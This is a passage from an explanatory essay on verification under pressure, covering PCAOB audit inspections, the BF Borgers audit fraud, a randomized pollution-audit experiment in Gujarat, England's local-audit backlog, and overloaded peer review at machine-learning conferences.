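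The post suggests that pressure on the regulator explains at least part of the rest. The SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. An audit firm can challenge findings in a draft report, and the board can remove them before publication. In 2025 all four reports had the same date, but in 2026 their dates were spread over nine weeks, possibly because the board took time to consider some firms' objections. The law keeps this process secret, and the post describes its explanation as speculative.

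Some evidence suggests otherwise. In 2025, the PCAOB's acting chair reported that preliminary results showed the large firms improving. The new chair didn't take office until February 2026, so the new board can't be responsible for the whole improvement. Deficiency rates also fell steeply at smaller US firms, which have much less political influence than the Big Four, although a regulator that had become more lenient towards everyone would produce the same pattern. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in staff and technology, including AI, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

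Results in other countries make the American improvement look more unusual. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes a survey by an international group of audit regulators, in which the share of inspected listed-company audits with at least one finding has risen since 2022. If the large networks had found a much better way to audit, we might expect it to spread to their members in other countries, though that may take time. Audits by the largest US firms have probably improved, but by less than the fall to 8% suggests.

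The PCAOB has shrunk. The House of Representatives voted in 2025 to abolish it, but the Senate removed that provision. Ellis (2026) reports that its budget fell by 9%, its staff by about 5%, and the fee that finances it by 18.4%, to $306 million. That fee equals about $390,000 for each of the 780 audits that inspectors examined in 2025. It also pays for enforcement, writing standards and inspecting the auditors of brokerage firms, so an inspection costs less than that, but re-checking professional work is still expensive.

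Penalties have become rarer too. The PCAOB took 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) puts the fines at around $17.6 million, half the previous total. Most of those cases were complete before the former chair, Erica Williams, had to leave in July. Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts the fewest actions since 2021.

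Demetrios Logothetis, the new chair of the PCAOB, wants inspectors to use the audit firms' own internal assessments to identify risky clients. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that he thinks this could allow the board to inspect more audits. It may well save time, since the firms know their clients better than the inspectors do. But it would also give the firms some influence over which of their audits the board inspects, so the random selections would matter more as a safeguard.

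Logothetis also wants a permanent inspection programme for the auditors of brokerage firms by early 2027. According to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026), inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75%.

### BF Borgers: audits sold in bulk and not done

The US audit firm BF Borgers shows how an auditor can sell its signature without doing the work. In May 2024, the SEC charged the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with fraud affecting more than 1,500 company filings between January 2021 and June 2023, or more than two per working day (SEC, 2024). The firm had 369 clients whose filings relied on its work during this period. The best known was Donald Trump's social media company (White, 2024).

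The SEC found that at least 75% of the filings relied on audits or reviews that broke the PCAOB's standards. Borgers had staff copy a client's workpapers from earlier audits, change the dates and present them as records of new work. The files described planning meetings that never took place. A second reviewer must check an audit before the firm can issue its report. The files showed approval by both Borgers and a second reviewer, but neither had checked the work.

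Borgers and the firm agreed to pay $14 million in total and accepted a permanent ban from auditing for SEC purposes, without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was roughly $9,300 per filing, or $38,000 per client. The ban ended the business, but the SEC's announcement doesn't give the firm's fees, so it's unclear whether the penalty exceeded the profit from the scheme.

The clients got the audit opinions they needed to file their accounts. The SEC says the firm had falsely promised them that its work would meet the standards, and some may have believed it. But a company that wanted only the signature had no reason to ask how one firm could handle so many audits. The law creates demand for an audit opinion, but someone else has to check that a real audit supports it.

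The faked files also show why it is hard for regulators to check auditors. An inspector who reads workpapers can see that a test is missing or that a sample was too small. Copied papers may contain a complete set of tests, so the inspector has to compare them with last year's files or ask the people who supposedly attended the meetings. curl's maintainers had a similar problem with the invented debugger session, but they could run the program themselves.

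### Fees and the supply of accountants

Most of an audit's cost is people's time. Suppose an audit firm agrees to a fee of $1 million and expects the work to take 4,000 hours at a cost of $200 an hour, leaving a profit of $200,000. If the auditors spend another 500 hours investigating something odd, the firm loses half of that profit unless the client agrees to pay more. The firm pays for the extra care immediately, while investors get most of the benefit. Inspections and lawsuits are supposed to correct this by making it expensive to do too little work as well.

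Auditors may also accept a low fee in the first year to win a client. In another 1981 paper, DeAngelo explained that competition leads them to do so because they expect to earn the money back once they know the client's books. Those later profits threaten the auditor's independence because the client can take them away. The low fee itself does not, since that money is gone whatever the auditor reports.

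The number of new accountants in the US fell for several years. Students earned almost 8% fewer bachelor's degrees in accounting in 2021–22 than in the year before, according to the American Institute of CPAs. Enrolment has since recovered and was about 12% higher in spring 2025 than a year earlier, but those students will need years of training and practice before they can lead an audit. Catalini and colleagues worry that AI will take away the junior work that gives checkers their experience, and fewer people were entering accounting even before AI could do much of that work.

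Large firms can respond to the shortage of accounting graduates by moving work abroad or automating it. Audit work sent to offshore service centres was one of the subjects that PCAOB inspectors singled out at Deloitte in 2025. The shortage has not visibly lowered audit quality, since deficiency rates fell from 2023 to 2025. But that comparison doesn't show what would have happened with more accountants, and small graduating classes would reduce the number of senior auditors only later.

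### The pollution audit experiment in Gujarat

Environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide the best evidence on what happens when the client stops choosing and paying the auditor. Since 1996 the state has required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and water, and sends a report to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board.

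Hardly anyone checked the audit reports, although the system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and anyone who filed a false report could lose the right to work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical plant in the study cost around 40,000 rupees ($800), so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

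Duflo and colleagues worked with the Control Board to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. They randomly put 233 plants into the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money instead of from the plant.
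- Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also re-measured pollution at some of the plants in the old system, where auditors did not expect it. The study could then compare what auditors reported under each system with an independent measurement. These are the approximate shares of readings within the legal limit:

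| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the re-check | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit, and the new system cut this by about 80%. The false readings were often just below the limit, presumably because auditors thought those would attract the least attention. For particles in the air, auditors in the old system reported 7% of plants as over the limit, while the re-checks found 59%. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors still reported more readings just below the particle limit than the re-checks did.

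Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. This is strong evidence that the problem was mostly the second factor in DeAngelo's definition, because the firms already knew how to measure pollution and reported it more honestly when their income no longer depended on the plant.

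### The fall in pollution

Duflo and colleagues measured pollution again about six months after the last audits. Plants in the new system emitted on average 0.21 standard deviations less than plants in the old one (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.41). The reduction was mainly in water pollution, with no significant change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers limited the influence of the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

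The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. This makes sense, because those plants had serious penalties to fear from an accurate audit. When the Control Board's own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the Board threatened to close it or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases, compared with less than 10% when a plant exceeded the limit by under half.

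Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They call these figures tentative because the value of cleaner air and water is hard to measure and their estimate of what plants spent to reduce pollution is incomplete.

### What the experiment cannot separate

The plants in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment, payment from the central pool, the higher fee or the re-checks made the most difference. Testing every combination of the four changes would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too small for reliable results. Some combinations would also make little sense. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, whoever paid the fee.

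The evidence about individual parts of the new system is weaker. The readings that auditors reported under it rose by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old system, at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Duflo and colleagues take this as a sign that the bonus worked. But around then auditors also learned how the researchers had scored their first-year reports, and knowing that someone was comparing the numbers might have had an effect even without the money.

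Higher pay alone probably would not have worked. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per audit than under the old system, but taking the measurements properly cost them an extra 26,000. An auditor who expected no re-check would have earned more by continuing to invent readings. The re-checks gave auditors a reason to do the work. The higher fee covered most of the extra cost and may also have given them more to lose if they were caught.

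### What follows for company audits

The experiment shows that auditors who depend on their clients can produce very unreliable reports even when the law threatens them with severe penalties, but company audits may not be as bad. A Gujarat auditor was usually a small business selling a cheap report that the regulator barely read. The Big Four have valuable reputations, and regulators, investors and journalists study their clients' accounts. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation should work better in a market with a few large firms, but say recent American history suggests it is not enough without a regulator.

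The re-checks would be the hardest part to copy. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant again. A company's profit depends on thousands of records and on estimates such as how many customers will fail to pay, so a second measurement would be nearly as much work as the first and might reach a different but equally defensible answer. PCAOB inspections take less work because they test whether the auditor's files support its opinion, not whether the opinion was right. Regulators could still re-check a few facts with clear answers, such as a bank balance or the existence of a warehouse full of goods. These checks would be more likely to expose faked workpapers than reading the workpapers is.

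Random assignment also has a drawback for large companies that it didn't have in Gujarat, where a visit took about a day. Auditors need a long time to learn how a large company works, and changing firms every year would repeatedly lose that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for longer periods. Even then, a company might get a firm that doesn't know its industry, and with only four very large firms, there may be few suitable candidates.

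A central pool of money would be easier to arrange. Companies and brokers already fund the PCAOB through a mandatory fee that doesn't depend on what its inspectors find. Audit fees could go through a similar fund, but this would achieve little if managers could still dismiss an auditor they disliked. Somebody would also have to set the fees. The researchers in Gujarat chose a price that roughly covered the cost of the measurements, but a public body under pressure to save money might set it too low. The audits of English local councils illustrate this danger.

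## Local government audits in England: low fees and a backlog

A central body chooses the auditor and negotiates the fee for most English councils, much as the researchers in Gujarat did for the plants in their experiment. This makes it harder for a council to put pressure on its auditor, but the central body still has to get the fee right. By 2023 almost 1,000 audits of councils, police forces and fire services were overdue.

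### One buyer and five firms

Until 2015 a public body called the Audit Commission appointed the auditors of English councils and wrote the code they followed. The government then abolished it and divided its work, as the National Audit Office's *Timeliness of local auditor reporting on local government in England, 2020* (2021) describes. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, took over the code. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the accounting regulator, inspected the larger audits and a professional body inspected the rest. Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), a company created by the Local Government Association, hired the auditors and set the fees for councils that joined its scheme, as nearly all did. Sir John Kingman, who reviewed the FRC in 2018, found that no single body was looking for problems across the whole system.

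In 2017 PSAA held a competition for the next five years of audits, in which price counted for half the marks. Five firms won contracts, and two of them got 70% of the work by value. The National Audit Office says fees had fallen but not by how much. In the next competition, in 2022, the winning firms asked for 151% more for the same work, which suggests how low the earlier fees were. Total fees in 2022–23 were about £50 million, according to Peters's *Warning of £75m audit fee increase*. That is a little over £100,000 per audited body, or roughly 5p for every £100 these bodies spent.

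Sir Tony Redmond reviewed the system for the government in 2020. He concluded that the fee structure did not let auditors do their job in an entirely satisfactory way, and he was concerned about the balance between price and quality in their contracts.

### More work and too few people to do it

Each audit came to require more work during the contracts. After the construction company Carillion and other large firms collapsed, the FRC demanded more evidence from auditors generally, including those of councils. Much of the extra work went into checking property and pension valuations. A council has to value its offices and swimming pools even if it will never sell them, and the auditor has to question the valuer's assumptions. These valuations have little bearing on whether the council can pay its bills next year, and many council finance directors thought the effort misplaced. Some councils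 had also bought commercial property or set up companies, which made their accounts harder to audit.

Firms could ask PSAA for an additional fee when an audit needed substantially more work, but PSAA calculated that fee at the old hourly rates. PSAA's *The 2023/24 fee scale* shows that in 2022–23 these ran from £45 for the most junior staff to £165 for a partner. A firm that could earn more from other clients therefore had little reason to want the extra hours.

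Experienced auditors were also scarce. Only a registered "key audit partner" may sign off a council's audit. There were 98 in spring 2021 and 99 at the time of the National Audit Office's *Progress update* (2023), or one for every five local bodies. Twenty had joined the register in between, so about 19 must have left. These partners also had NHS audits to sign. Most were over 50, and a parliamentary committee spoke of a "missing generation" behind them.

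The audit staff below them left for better-paid or less stressful work. Their replacements had to learn about each council from the beginning and sometimes repeated tests a colleague had already done. Councils were also losing qualified accountants, so auditors waited longer for answers.

### Why audits became late

The next table combines National Audit Office figures with later ones from PSAA's *February 2026 audit opinion data*. The financial year ends on 31 March.

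| Financial year | Months from year-end to deadline | Finished on time |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 6 | 97% |
| 2016–17 | 6 | 95% |
| 2017–18 | 4 | 87% |
| 2018–19 | 4 | 57% |
| 2019–20 | 8 | 45% |
| 2020–21 | 6 | 9% |
| 2021–22 | 8 | 12% |
| 2022–23 | 6 | 1% |
| 2023–24 | 11 | 90% |
| 2024–25 | 11 | 92% |

The recovery in the last two rows comes mostly from new rules that allow an auditor to finish without checking the accounts.

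Before those rules, the deadline applied to the council and not to its auditor. A council without an audit opinion could meet its legal duty by publishing a notice explaining the delay. PSAA believed it had no power to make firms finish by a particular date, and firms lost little by finishing late. They risked more by doing poor work. In January 2022 the FRC fined a firm £250,000 over one local audit, more than twice the average fee.

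An auditor with too few staff would therefore rather finish late than do careless work, and the inspection results fit this. In 2020 the FRC judged that 40% of the local audits it inspected needed no more than limited improvement. In 2021 and 2022 the figure was 70%, while the share of audits finished on time fell sharply. The FRC inspected only 15 to 20 audits in a typical year and chose risky ones, so the improvement may be partly due to chance.

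Delays also caused further delays, because staff who were still finishing one year's audit could not start the next. By November 2022, 632 audits were overdue. About 460 more missed the September 2023 deadline, which is probably when the backlog peaked. ICAEW, the accountants' institute, puts it at almost 1,000 in *More local government bodies receive disclaimed audit opinions* (2026).

The government could also no longer treat a late audit as a warning sign that something might be wrong at the council, because most audits were late.

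### Closing old years without checking them

In 2024 the government gave up on completing the old audits. Regulations that took effect that September set "backstop" dates, by which councils had to publish their accounts with an auditor's opinion even if the auditor had not finished. Accounts for all years up to 2022–23 were due by 13 December 2024, those for 2023–24 by 28 February 2025, and those for 2024–25 by 27 February 2026.

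An auditor who lacked the evidence by then issued a *disclaimed* opinion, which gives no assurance about the accounts at all. An auditor who had checked most of the accounts could issue a *qualified* opinion, which gives assurance on everything except the problems it names. PSAA (2026) published the position at the end of February 2026:

| Opinion | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 184 (40%) | 183 (40%) |
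| Qualified | 13 (3%) | 48 (11%) |
| Disclaimed | 245 (53%) | 190 (42%) |
| Not yet delivered | 18 (4%) | 36 (8%) |

The backstop caused all but two of the disclaimed opinions in each year. For 2024–25, 231 of 457 bodies (51%) received a clean or qualified opinion, and so some real assurance, within eleven months. For 2018–19, 57% had received an opinion within four months, and people already thought the system was in serious trouble.

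In a March 2026 statement to Parliament, ministers said the backstops had "successfully cleared the backlog". This is true in the sense that few old audits are still open, but EY's *From reset to recovery* says it came "at the cost of assurance". The loss of assurance also affects the national accounts. In June 2026 the head of the National Audit Office disclaimed the combined accounts of the whole UK public sector for the third year in a row, because so many English council accounts had gone unchecked.

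### What it costs to rebuild assurance

A disclaimed opinion also makes the next audit harder. Suppose a council reports that its reserves grew from £20 million to £22 million during the year. The auditor may be able to confirm the £22 million, but nobody has checked the £20 million. If the council really started the year with £23 million, its reserves fell by £1 million. Auditors therefore have to test old balances, often over several years, before they can give a clean opinion again.

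The government is paying councils a grant for this and announced £49 million in July 2025. The formula in its technical note, *Audit build-back grant 2024 to 2025*, puts the cost of rebuilding at 132% of a council's 2023–24 audit fee after one disclaimed year and 151% after two. The second year adds little, presumably because most of the work is establishing one reliable set of opening balances.

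If these figures are about right, skipping an audit costs more than doing it. In PSAA's example, one council's audit cost £182,326 in 2023–24 and would have cost £72,640 at the old prices. If its 2022–23 audit was the only one disclaimed, the council saved at most £72,640, and rebuilding would cost about £241,000. The percentages may be too high, because they are based on estimates that the audit firms supplied in summer 2024, and these firms will be paid for the work. They would have to be more than three times too high for this council to save money overall.

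Firms also incurred costs dealing with the backlog as a whole. PSAA is adding a one-off charge of 7% of the 2024–25 fee at councils with a disclaimed or qualified opinion, according to its *August 2026 update* (2026), and the grant covers this charge too.

### Price, regulation, complexity or late accounts?

Several things changed at almost the same time, so the timing doesn't show which cause mattered most. For 2017–18 the government brought the deadline forward by two months, and the share of audits finished on time fell from 95% to 87%. A year later the contracts from the 2017 competition began, the FRC started its first round of inspections under the new system, and the share fell to 57%. The shorter deadline can't be the main explanation, since auditors did worse when they later had eight months. Covid can't be either, because it began after the 2018–19 deadline, though it made the following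 years harder.

Between 2018–19 and 2019–20, the share of audits finished on time fell from 81% to 54% at county councils but only from 62% to 58% at police and fire bodies. PSAA hired the same firms for both under the same contracts, so low prices alone don't explain the difference. Councils' more complicated accounts or the extra work that Covid gave their finance staff may explain it.

Audit firms put some of the blame on councils that weren't ready for them. This is hard to test because the National Audit Office found no published information on how good councils' draft accounts were or whether they arrived on time. The delays affected all five firms, which finished between 37% and 54% of their 2019–20 audits on time.

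In PSAA's example, the council's basic fee for 2022–23 was £52,140. Extra work that had become routine, together with new requirements, added £20,500, or 39%. The new contract prices then added £109,686. About five-sixths of the total increase was therefore a higher price for work that auditors already had to do. Firms may have charged more to cover the risk of fines and because they knew PSAA had few other bidders, so the higher price may not have been entirely a correction of fees that had been too low.

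Most likely, regulation and complexity created the extra work, and low fees kept firms from hiring the people to do it. Either problem alone might have been manageable. Auditors finished at least 95% of audits on time when fees were already under pressure but the work was lighter.

### How much capacity did higher fees buy?

For the 2022 competition, PSAA cut the weight it gave to price from 50% to 20%, offered small packages of work to newcomers and let firms bid before they had registered as local auditors. Three firms entered and two left, so the number of firms rose from five to six. The two largest firms' share fell from 70% to 59%. Even at two and a half times the old price, PSAA found auditors for only 96.5% of the work in the first round and needed a second round to reach 99.5%.

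The higher fees first applied to the audits of 2023–24, and PSAA expected the total to rise from £50 million to £125 million. In that year 179 bodies had a clean opinion by the backstop date, and a year later 183 did. Clean opinions would rise slowly even if the higher fees had added capacity, because a council with unchecked balances can't get one until its auditor has checked them, however many staff the firm has hired. Qualified opinions rose from 13 to 48, which suggests that some of this work is under way.

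Higher fees can attract bids within months, but new auditors take years to train. Until then, a firm that hires an experienced auditor is often taking one from another firm. PSAA's *Consultation outcome* records that councils, when consulted on later fees, still complained about junior or overseas staff who knew little about local government accounts. Fees have since risen by an average of about 3% for 2025–26 and 4.5% for 2026–27, mostly for inflation. PSAA has extended the current contracts to March 2030, according to Find a Tender (2025), so it will not soon hold a new competition that could test whether more firms are willing to bid.

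The alternative to training more auditors is to require less auditing. The government has raised the size thresholds in the audit rules to free up auditors' time, and PSAA argues that the volume of work has to come down. This could be quicker, especially if it removes the property valuations that few people use.

### The Local Audit Office

In 2020, Redmond had recommended a single body to oversee local audit. The government preferred to give most of that role to a planned accounting regulator, which it then repeatedly delayed. Parliament created the Local Audit Office in April 2026, and it opened on 1 December (Eichler, 2026, *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts*). It will appoint and oversee auditors and set their standards, taking on its duties in stages until April 2027. Ministers can ask it to examine councils whose accounts are persistently late or inadequate.

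The new office is also expected to set the fees from 2027–28, according to PSAA's *2026/27 auditor appointments and audit fee scale* (2026). It will then be able to consider the price, the amount of work and the supply of auditors together, which nobody could do after 2015. The government also plans to provide some audits publicly, so that councils depend less on six private firms. Bill Butler, who chairs both PSAA and the new office, told MPs in June that the system had left "intensive care" but was still in "high dependency" (quoted in Lepper, *Survey reveals audit still struggling*, 2026).

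A reorganisation of local government will make the recovery harder to track. In July the government announced that 38 new authorities would replace 134 existing councils. This will reduce the number of audits each year, but a new authority may inherit unchecked balances from several predecessors.

The deadlines are also getting shorter. Auditors have ten months for the 2025–26 accounts and eight for the 2026–27 accounts. The last time they had eight months, for the 2021–22 accounts, they finished 12% of audits on time.

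## Peer review: unpaid checking under record submissions

Experienced auditors remained scarce in England even at higher fees, and most experts who check research papers are unpaid. The largest conferences in machine learning, the field that produces AI systems, receive at least twice as many papers as they did a few years ago.

### How review works, and why people do it unpaid

A researcher can send a paper to a journal at any time of year. An editor rejects papers that are clearly unsuitable and asks specialists to review the rest. Two or three usually agree to review each paper. They report on its faults, the authors revise it, and the editor decides whether to publish it, often after a second round. This can take months, but an editor who can't find a reviewer right away can keep looking.

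Machine learning relies more on conferences, where an acceptance counts for about as much as publication in a good journal does elsewhere. The three largest are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each has one annual deadline, so it needs thousands of reviewers at once. At least three reviewers normally score each paper without knowing who wrote it. The authors reply, the reviewers may change their scores, and an area chair, who handles about a dozen papers, recommends a decision. Senior area chairs and programme chairs settle the difficult cases.

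In a post about its 2027 rules, ICLR divides a reviewer's job into two questions: whether convincing evidence supports the paper's main claims, and whether the finding is new and important, which ICLR calls entirely subjective. Only the first is verification. It mostly has an objective answer, but finding it can take a huge amount of work. A reviewer with a few hours to spare may notice a missing comparison or a faulty argument, but can rarely repeat the experiments.

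In return for their work, reviewers see new research early, and editors and senior colleagues learn who is reliable. Many also feel an obligation to review because other people review their papers. If each paper has three authors and needs three reviews, there are enough reviews when each author reviews one paper for every paper they co-write. Traditionally nobody tracked this, so a researcher could submit many papers and review few.

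### The hours reviewers give, and how often they refuse

Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimated that reviewers worldwide spent more than 100 million hours on peer review in 2020. They valued the time of reviewers in the United States alone at over $1.5 billion. They estimated how many reviews journals had received and assumed each took about six hours. Both inputs are uncertain because most journals don't publish how many papers they reject, and reviewers report their own hours. If the true average was four hours, the total would be a third lower. The estimate is most useful as a baseline from before reviewers had capable language models.

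Editors were finding it harder to recruit reviewers well before then. Fox, Albert and Vines (2017) studied six journals in ecology and evolution and found that 56% of invitations led to a review in 2003 but only 37% in 2015. To get three reviews, an editor had to send about five invitations in 2003 and eight in 2015. People who got more invitations in a year were more likely to refuse, but the average number per person hardly changed because the journals widened their pool of reviewers as submissions grew. The same people may have been getting more requests from other journals, which the researchers could not measure.

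There is little evidence on how often people refuse to review for machine-learning conferences. NeurIPS (2026) invited 1,021 people, mostly from its lists of the best reviewers of past years, to assess workshop proposals, and recruited 353 of them (35%). The rate for ordinary reviewing may differ, because assessing workshop proposals is a smaller and less familiar duty than reviewing papers.

### Does paying reviewers help?

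Two journals recently tried paying reviewers. At *Critical Care Medicine*, Cotton, Alam and colleagues (2025) tested an offer of $250 per review. The journal alternated between periods with and without the offer.

| | Offered $250 | Offered nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 414 | 301 |
| Agreed to review | 53% | 48% |
| Delivered a review | 50% | 42% |
| Typical time to deliver | 11 days | 12 days |

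The editors rated the paid and unpaid reviews about equally good. The difference in how many invitees agreed to review could easily be due to chance, but the difference in how many delivered a review is just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. For every 100 invitations, offering payment produces about 50 reviews for $12,450 instead of 42 for nothing, so each additional review costs roughly $1,640. Most of the money goes to people who would have reviewed anyway, as with Google's higher bug bounties.

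*Biology Open* paid reviewers £220 per review, but it also signed them up in advance and required a quick answer (Gorelick and Clark, 2025). Papers in the trial got their reviews in under five working days on average, compared with 38 days under the ordinary process, and the editors were satisfied with the quality. But the trial was small, the journal didn't choose the papers at random, and its own editors judged the result. Its invitation acceptance rate also can't be compared with the one at *Critical Care Medicine*, because the *Biology Open* reviewers had already agreed to be available.

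Payment probably wasn't the main reason *Biology Open*'s reviews were fast. Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) separated the effects of money and deadlines, which *Biology Open* could not do, by randomly dividing 1,500 reviewers at the *Journal of Public Economics* into groups. Cutting the deadline from six weeks to four made reviews substantially faster without any payment. Adding $100 for meeting the shorter deadline made them faster still. Neither change had much effect on quality or on how many people agreed to review.

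The trials suggest that journals can use payment to speed up reviews more easily than to persuade more people to review. Each trial also tested only one journal. If every journal offered $250, the payment would give reviewers no reason to favour one over another, and some of the gain would disappear.

ICLR collected 76,139 reviews in 2026. Paying $250 for each would have cost about $19 million, or $975 per submitted paper.

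### Submissions grow faster than reviewers

NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*. The best available figure for 2026 is a headline in NetEase's *投稿破 3 万、OpenAI 帮审稿* (2026), which puts submissions above 30,000. If both figures cover the same parts of the conference, submissions rose by at least 39% in a year.

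ICML grew even faster. Its main track received 24,661 submissions for 2026 and accepted 6,552 (ICML, 2026). Chen (2026), in *算力之外的博弈*, gives a slightly lower 23,918 submissions for 2026 and 12,107 for 2025. By either 2026 count, submissions roughly doubled in a year.

ICLR's growth in papers can be compared with its growth in reviewers. ICLR reports 19,525 submissions and 18,054 reviewers for 2026. *Let Papers Flow* (2026), a position paper about how conferences should respond to the growth in submissions, gives the 2025 figures.

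| ICLR | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 11,603 | 19,525 |
| Reviewers | 18,325 | 18,054 |
| Reviews per reviewer if each paper gets three | 1.9 | 3.2 |

Submissions rose by 68% while the reviewer count fell slightly. The 2026 count covers people who delivered a review, and the 2025 count may include some who did not, so the number of active reviewers may have risen a little, but clearly by far less than submissions.

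Reviewers in 2026 actually wrote about 4.2 reviews each, more than the table's minimum. Using Aczel and colleagues' figure of six hours per review, that is 25 hours of unpaid work per person and about 457,000 hours in total. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers, which works out to 14 reviews, or about 85 hours, per accepted paper. Most of the work went into rejected or withdrawn papers, although some of those will have improved from the reviews.

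The reviewers also had only two weeks to review five papers each, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, which summarises a news report in *Nature*. At six hours each, the reviews would take 30 hours, or nearly two full working days a week on top of a job.

Far fewer people oversee the reviewers. NeurIPS had 1,663 area chairs in 2025, or one for every 13 papers, and 199 senior area chairs, or one for every 108. An ICML area chair who blogs as leimao writes in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* that they were assigned 16 papers, substantially more than at any earlier conference, and had to work weekends to get through them.

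Some people who agree to review a paper never do. According to a NeurIPS post cited in *Let Papers Flow*, about 35% of reviewers were unresponsive in the 2025 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results. The organisers had to find emergency replacements, and decisions came late. One small track may not be typical, but an unpaid reviewer who disappears generally loses much less than an auditor who abandons a client.

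### How noisy review already was

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it. In 2014 and again in 2021, it sent about a tenth of its submissions to two committees, which judged them independently. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* The yearly submission totals below come from Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*.

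| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the conference | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Disagreement if both had decided by lottery | 39% | 35% |

The last row shows how much the committees would have disagreed if each had accepted as many papers as it really did but picked them at random. Real review produced about a third less disagreement. In both years, each committee would have rejected around half of the papers that the other accepted.

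The committees agreed much more about weak papers. In 2021, roughly two-thirds of the papers they shared were rejected by both. Cortes and Lawrence later found no relation between review scores and citation counts among the accepted 2014 papers, but some relation among the rejected ones. Reviewers seem much better at identifying poor work than at ranking good work. Some of this disagreement is about importance, on which careful experts can reasonably differ, so the experiments don't show that half of all acceptances were mistakes about correctness.

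Review did not become visibly noisier between the two experiments, even though submissions increased more than fivefold. The 2014 sample was small, so the data are consistent with a rise in disagreement of up to about four percentage points, but not with a larger one.

Both experiments predate ChatGPT and the latest growth in submissions. The NeurIPS chairs believe that scale has since made review noisier. In 2025 they had to recruit more area chairs who had nominated themselves, so more area chairs were new to the job, and the conference now covers subjects with few experienced reviewers. The chairs had also seen evidence of reviewers colluding, so they relied less on reviewers' requests for papers and more on automatic matching. They expected this to add a different kind of noise but thought it was worthwhile.

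The chairs also noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end a long argument with the authors, but stayed silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair. In DeAngelo's terms, these reviewers had found a problem but stopped reporting it. All of this is informed opinion rather than measurement. Another double review of a tenth of the papers would settle the question, but at NeurIPS's current size it would require roughly 3,000 extra sets of reviews.

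Anonymity normally protects reviewers from worse pressure. During ICLR's 2026 discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing software and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the papers. Reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion followed immediately. ICLR froze the discussion, reset scores to what they were before authors replied, and gave each paper a new area chair. The relationship between scores and acceptances was much the same as in earlier years, but these measures gave area chairs a lot more work.

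Noise can also increase the number of submissions. ICML warns that when scores are noisy, authors submit more borderline papers in the hope of getting lucky. Suppose a paper has an independent 25% chance at each of three conferences, and its authors try them in turn until one accepts it. The paper has a 58% chance of being accepted and, with four reviews per attempt, will use about nine reviews on average. Noisy decisions therefore add to reviewers' workload, which may well make later decisions noisier.

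### Making authors review

The conferences have responded by turning the old sense of obligation into a rule. Under reciprocal reviewing, people who submit papers must review other people's papers. ICML requires every submission to have at least one author who agrees to review. Anyone with four or more submissions must also help, as a reviewer or in a more senior role, according to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*. There are some exceptions. Reviewers who neglect the duty may have all their own papers rejected.

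Having each paper supply a reviewer solves part of the problem of unpaid work, because more submissions now bring more reviewers. If every paper supplies one reviewer and needs four reviews, each reviewer must write four, however large the conference becomes. But there are too few reviewers when one person is nominated for several papers, or when a paper has no qualified author. About 20% of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. Those roughly 3,900 papers needed some 15,600 reviews from people who had already done enough reviewing to cover their own papers.

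The rule also changes who reviews and why. Editors invite people they consider experts, who are free to decline. A researcher who has to review in order to submit a paper may do only enough to avoid the penalty.

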